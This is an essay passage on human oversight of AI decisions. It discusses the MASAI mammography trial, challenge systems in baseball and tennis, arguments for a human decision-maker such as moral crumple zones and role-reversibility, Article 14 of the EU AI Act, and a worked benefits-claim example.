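Judging first can prevent mistakes by doctors who would otherwise hardly look at the case. It also takes longer and gives them a chance to abandon a right answer. Doctors need some way to tell when to stand by their first answer, such as regularly finding out who was right, if their second is to be better. The researchers gave them no such help in the trial, and lowered the AI's reliability much faster than most real faults would. The doctors also had no patient to examine. The trial doesn't show how the procedure would work with a reliable AI over several months. Doctors might benefit from the practice over that period. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) argue in *Chest auscultation* that comparing the machine's output with what one hears oneself can counteract the loss of skill.

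### Using AI scores to set the number of readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. This catches cancers that one reader would miss, but it uses a lot of specialists' time on scans from healthy women. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the trial's main results.

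The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. If one scan in ten scored 10, 100 scans would need 110 readings instead of 200. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the actual reduction in workload was 44%.

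The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and it did.

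Some coverage claims more than that. AusDoc's headline credits the AI with cutting interval cancers by 12%. But this is a difference between about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 women between two equally good procedures. The reported falls in large and aggressive interval cancers are based on even smaller numbers.

The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers is stronger. It detected 29% more, with no increase in false positives. Epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 73.8% under standard reading, and that the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Judging from the other figures, sensitivity with AI was about 80%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

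Based on those figures, AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been detected within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those women would harm them unnecessarily. Longer follow-up could help show how many cancers there were of each kind.

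The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the radiologists' readings were not independent of its assessment. The trial can't separate the benefit of these marks from the benefit of choosing where to use a second reader. It shows that radiologists using this AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it. But because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, it can't show whether radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI would have done alone.

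Compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this procedure can prevent oversights, because the AI draws attention to areas that both might have missed. But it adds a risk that the AI will give a cancer a low score and the only radiologist will also miss it, when a second one would have seen it. The AI therefore needs to give high scores to most of the cancers that a single radiologist would miss. The programme also needs to keep counting interval cancers, because a software update or a change of scanner could make the scores less reliable, and the first sign might appear only a year or two later.

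### Challenges in baseball

In professional baseball, the umpire makes each call first, and a machine reviews it only on request. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give them first base. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge these calls, and a camera system then gives a binding ruling.

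*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for challenges. Only the batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge, and they must do so immediately. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one more for each extra inning.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 of the calls (54%), according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate. In 983 games from the second half of the season, players challenged about 3% of the calls they could have.

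A team has to decide when a challenge is worth the risk of losing it. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, measure both sides in expected runs, the number of runs that teams score on average from a given situation. A player should challenge when:

chance that the call is wrong > cost of losing the challenge ÷ (gain from overturning the call + cost of losing the challenge)

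Two examples come from the first inning of different games. Starling Marte took a third strike with two runners on base, and overturning the call would have been worth 0.782 runs. Nathaniel Lowe took a first strike with nobody on base, where overturning the call was worth 0.032 runs. If losing a challenge sacrifices 0.1 runs (an invented figure), Marte should have challenged if he thought there was more than an 11% chance that the umpire was wrong, while Lowe needed to be 76% sure. Lowe challenged and won, but Marte did not challenge, although public tracking data put his pitch outside the zone. In the researchers' model, a player with an accurate but uncertain impression of Marte's pitch would have estimated a 39% chance that the umpire was wrong.

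Teams can therefore use their challenges well and still lose many of them. Players won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth. A lower standard makes sense late in the game because there is little left to save a challenge for. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculate that their rule would have had a lower success rate than the players' own choices but recovered more runs, 0.536 per game for the two teams combined compared with 0.452. The gain is about 19%, but only one extra run every 12 games. The calculation assumes that the rest of each game would have gone the same way.

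The same reasoning applies to people who override an AI. Human correction counts right and wrong overrides equally, so a person can fail its test and still be worth keeping if their right overrides prevent much worse mistakes than their wrong ones cause.

Success rates also mislead when there are few attempts. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) reports that the Dodgers' manager barred outfielder Andy Pages from challenging after he lost 14 of 25 challenges in the regular season and another in the playoffs. But an average batter would lose at least 14 of 25 almost 40% of the time. The manager may have had other reasons, but the regular-season record alone is poor evidence that Pages judges pitches worse than other batters.

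South Korea's league has used cameras for every ball and strike call since 2024, which shows that full automation was possible and that American baseball chose to leave some mistakes uncorrected. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that in American baseball's 2024 survey, 47% of fans preferred letting players challenge the umpire's calls, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% preferred full automation. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges. Lee and colleagues confirm that players let many calls stand that the system would have overturned.

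### How officials respond to review

Umpires also changed how they called pitches. Lee and colleagues compared more than 4 million calls from 2015 to 2026 and found that the zone umpires called in 2026 moved closer to the automated zone than earlier trends predicted. Umpires' consistency kept improving at about the same rate as before. After an overturned call, they adjusted nearby calls for a while, but the change did not reliably last into the next game. The league changed its definition of the strike zone at the same time. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this by measuring every season against the same reference zone, but umpires may have changed their calls because of the new definition, the challenges, or both.

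Tennis allows a cleaner comparison because the court lines did not move. Professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls in 2006, using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) had Hawk-Eye records from 109 men's matches before players could challenge calls and 589 afterwards, so they could check the officials' calls in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

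Officials started calling more close balls "in". The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. A likely reason is that mistaken "out" calls are more awkward to correct. An "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point.

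The table shows the mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| With challenges, first call | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Total mistakes fell from about 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 close calls. Successful challenges accounted for about 3.4 of that drop, and better first calls for 1.4. The improvement in first calls is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the matches. Officials showed no sign of taking less care overall because they expected the system to catch their mistakes, but their error rate on very close serves rose by 7.3 points.

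Predictions of what review will achieve can be wrong if they ignore the officials' shift towards "in" calls. If officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, challenges would have left 3.7 mistaken "in" calls and 6.5 mistaken "out" calls per 100. Because officials changed how they made calls, slightly more mistaken "in" calls and many fewer mistaken "out" calls remained. If a mistaken "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call, review would be worth less than such a prediction suggests. In medicine, where a missed cancer may be far worse than a false alarm, a similar shift in which mistakes people make could matter more than the total number of mistakes.

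Tournaments did not introduce Hawk-Eye challenges at random, so other changes may have contributed to the shift between the two kinds of error. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift was smaller (10.2 points instead of 14.5) and could be due to chance (p = 0.152). Within matches, though, officials became less likely to make the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and this effect was stronger after a mistaken "out" call. This supports the view that they were responding to the reviews.

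A challenge system removes only the mistakes that somebody affected by them notices and thinks worth contesting. Tennis players challenged only about a third of mistaken "in" calls and a fifth of mistaken "out" calls. The system can also add mistakes, because officials may change their decisions to avoid the kind of reversal they most dislike. It needs challengers who can see the evidence for themselves, and a check that is quick and more accurate than the original decision. Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system used in tennis, gives a ruling in seconds, and its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. Few patients could tell from their own scan that a radiologist had missed something. A defendant may know a great deal that a bail judge doesn't, but no check can show whether someone still in jail would have come back to court.

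## Accountability and the case for a human decision

If an AI working alone made better bail decisions than any judge, with or without its help, accuracy would be no reason to keep the judge. Lawyers and philosophers have offered other reasons, which concern who answers for a decision, who has the standing to make it, and whether anyone looks at the individual case.

### Someone to answer for the decision

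The most familiar argument has three premises:

1. When a decision wrongly harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and bear the consequences.
2. A program can't do this, because it has no money, career or freedom to lose.
3. A person who made the decision can.

These premises show that some person must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it. The head of the agency that bought the program or the company that built it could answer for it. The manufacturer did so in the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose while its display indicated that it hadn't. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

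In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) agrees that humans should be accountable, since machines can't be held accountable in any way that serves justice, but she thinks the blame often falls on the wrong humans. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

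One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators relied on misleading readings, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

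Rules can create the same mismatch between responsibility and control. Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software controls it for most of a flight. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although people are bad at taking over suddenly. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off. When Elish wrote, it was the safety driver behind the wheel who faced possible criminal charges.

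Elish picked her cases to illustrate a pattern, and she studied public blame rather than legal liability, so her paper can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to make a different one, a condition that the argument from responsibility leaves out. Blame can also distort decisions, because an official who expects blame only for overruling the program will soon stop overruling it.

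### Judges who could face judgement

A second argument is about equality between the judge and the judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be the defendant, under the same laws and before a similar jury, so citizens impose verdicts on themselves. An AI never stands trial, so its verdicts would lack this equality.

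In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say the argument would still hold in certain areas of life even if machines produced better results by every practical measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, a human judge who could never face a harsh sentence might hand them out carelessly, or protect people of their own class. If that is the danger, an AI with no class to protect might be safe even though it could never be sentenced itself. The disagreement therefore depends on whether role-reversibility is only a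 safeguard, which a better one could replace, or whether being judged by one's equals is part of self-government, in which case no improvement in the AI would make up for its absence.

Even on the second view, the argument covers only some decisions. It fits a jury drawn from the public well, but a professional judge less well, because a wealthy judge is unlikely to be tried for sleeping rough. It hardly applies to the radiologist. She could become a patient herself, but a patient wants a correct reading, and reading a scan does not involve judging the patient.

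### Cases the rules did not foresee

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends what he calls individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully do this. A system trained on past cases generalises from them, so it gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded data.

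Suppose an agency stops a benefit after three missed appointments, and a claimant missed hers because she was nursing her dying father. A caseworker can ask whether the rule was meant for someone like her. She may well miss a fourth appointment, so a forecast that she will may be right, but her reason for missing the first three changes what it would be fair to do. Meehl's broken-leg case is similar, except that the special fact there changed the forecast.

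Discretion of this kind can also make decisions unfair or inconsistent. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the conflicting demands on judges, teachers and social workers, who have to treat everyone alike by following rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. No neutral formula settles how much of each is right. A caseworker who can make an exception for a grieving daughter can also refuse one to somebody she dislikes, and two caseworkers may treat the same story differently.

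People also generalise from earlier cases, whether or not they mean to. And the contrast between rigid software and flexible officials is weaker than when Binns and Green wrote, because a language model can now read a claimant's letter and propose an exception. The remaining argument is mostly about authority. Making an exception means setting aside, for one person, a rule that a legislature or agency approved for everyone. The public can reasonably want an official to make that decision, so that the claimant can question the person responsible and a superior can overrule them.

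### Whether the person has to make mistakes

None of these arguments depends on the person making errors. A caseworker who was never wrong could still explain her decisions, lose her job over them and notice when a rule didn't fit a case. A juror who judged evidence perfectly could still be a defendant one day.

Of the arguments for a human decision, the one from role-reversibility comes closest to depending on human fallibility. Part of its appeal is the thought "there but for the grace of God", which assumes that the juror could have done what the defendant did. That weakness concerns how the juror might behave, not how the juror weighs evidence. Having once been tempted to steal may make a juror more humane, but forgetting half the testimony has no such benefit.

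So bias and noise are a drawback of human decisions here, whereas in mandevillian intelligence they are supposed to produce the benefit. A court can reduce them with training, second opinions or a warning when a sentence is far out of line, without weakening the case for a human judge. Having her follow the AI every time to improve accuracy would undermine that case, because nobody would then be exercising the judgement that these arguments are meant to protect.

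### Oversight that nobody has tested

Many governments already have rules that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Others require that officials remain free to override the algorithm. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs all other relevant information.

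Green argues that rules requiring human oversight each assume abilities people have not shown. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without reading it. Officials who are free to override algorithms mostly do so badly. It is hard to help people understand an algorithm, since explanations can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Training doesn't reliably stop people from relying too much on algorithms either. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

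His second criticism is that such rules do harm by reassuring people. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if the court didn't trust it to do that, it should have kept the score out of the courtroom. Instead, the court accepted a doubtful tool because judges would make the final decision. Oversight rules also let agencies take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame the official when it doesn't, which creates a moral crumple zone.

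The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. A minority of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, and in three of Campagner and colleagues' seven datasets, clinicians using the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their screening tool's errors. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it.

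The proposal has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. Without that evidence, it may not use the algorithm. Second, the agency must publish this justification and win approval through a public, democratic review before using the algorithm. This makes the agency's leaders, who control the arrangement, answer for it.

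The main risk is that the agency's existing practice does not get the same scrutiny. If caseworkers currently decide badly on their own, their mistakes continue throughout a long review. A fair review would publish the same evidence about the caseworkers. It would also include evidence on aims other than accuracy, such as how many claimants received reasons they could understand, or how often an official made an exception and why.

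### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

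- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people know the system proposed the match, so their checks are not independent.

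Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If followed, this would give them much of what the operators Elish describes lacked.

The second item on the list refers to automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has mentioned a cognitive bias, and it is the only psychological bias in the Act. The Act defines it as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, so a radiologist who habitually approves every output unread shows automation bias even when the program is right.

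Laux and Ruschemeier see several problems with the clause. Because it requires awareness, a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. They argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely. The clause also addresses the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but workload, training and working conditions matter too, and the deployer controls those. It also does not cover the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A provider could comply by designing a system that encourages this mistake, and the person affected by the decision would bear some of the harm. The danger is real, since radiologists gave CheXpert's predictions too little weight.

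Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong decision rarely shows that the official relied too much on the system, so a court would probably need an expert to examine the records. The expert might check, for instance, whether an official approved each case within seconds. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decisions with. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. One more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably see no unfairness in this round. EU discrimination law, which relies less on such statistics, might support either view.

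Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch and no limit on how many correct outputs they may overturn. It also doesn't require anyone to record the overseer's own judgement before the system's answer appears. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the two together do better than either alone. Elsewhere the Act requires providers to document how accurate the system should be. A buyer could therefore know that a hiring program is right 90% of the time but not whether the person supervising it raises or lowers that figure. Technical standards could fill these gaps, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people use AI.

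These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. Regulators and companies could use the delay to test whether their overseers help.

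### A benefits claim

A worked example shows what a human decision might cost and what it might be worth. Suppose 10,000 people claim a disability benefit and 6,000 of them are entitled to it. An AI that decides alone wrongly refuses 400 people and wrongly pays another 400. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The agency could add a hearing, in which a caseworker meets the claimant, goes through the reasons for the refusal and can reverse it. Caseworkers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them, but also 10% of the right ones. The agency could hold a hearing before every refusal or only when a claimant appeals. Half of wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do a tenth of those rightly refused.

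| Procedure | Hearings | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Hearing on appeal | 560 | 240 | 436 | 676 |
| Hearing before every refusal | 4,000 | 80 | 760 | 840 |

Hearings on appeal reduce the total number of errors, although the caseworkers are no more skilled than in the last row. People who know they are entitled appeal more often, so claimants pick out the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. Caseworkers reverse 160 wrong refusals and only 36 correct ones.

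When every refused claimant gets a hearing, caseworkers reverse 320 wrong refusals and 360 correct ones, so the agency makes 40 more errors than the AI would alone. If only accuracy mattered, the agency should cancel the hearings. But a wrongly refused claimant may lose their home, while a wrong payment costs the public money. Compared with the AI alone, the hearings are worth having if a wrong refusal does at least 1.125 times as much harm as a wrong payment, before counting what the hearings cost.

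The case for a hearing before every refusal is weaker when the alternative is to hear appeals only. It prevents another 160 wrong refusals but adds 324 wrong payments and 3,440 hearings. Leaving aside the cost of the hearings, that is worth it only if a wrong refusal does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong payment. But the comparison assumes that half of the people wrongly refused would appeal. Green warns that a right to human review burdens people whom a decision has already harmed, and that many of them won't know about the right or have the means to use it. If only a tenth appealed, the threshold would fall from about twice the harm of a wrong payment to about 1.1 times.

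A hearing provides some things that a count of errors does not measure. The claimant hears the reasons for the decision, can raise matters the form did not ask about, and learns what to contest if she goes to court. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair than those by humans, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Those attitudes may change as people get used to AI, but the argument for an official who can make an exception does not depend on them, and it applies most strongly to the people the agency is about to refuse.

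An agency that accepts these reasons can still let the AI approve claims by itself, since few people will demand a hearing about a payment they will receive. Its caseworkers can then spend their time on the refusals. They need the whole file, enough time for each claimant and real freedom to reverse the AI's decisions. If they have five minutes per claim and a manager who queries every reversal, their role will mostly be to take the blame for those decisions.
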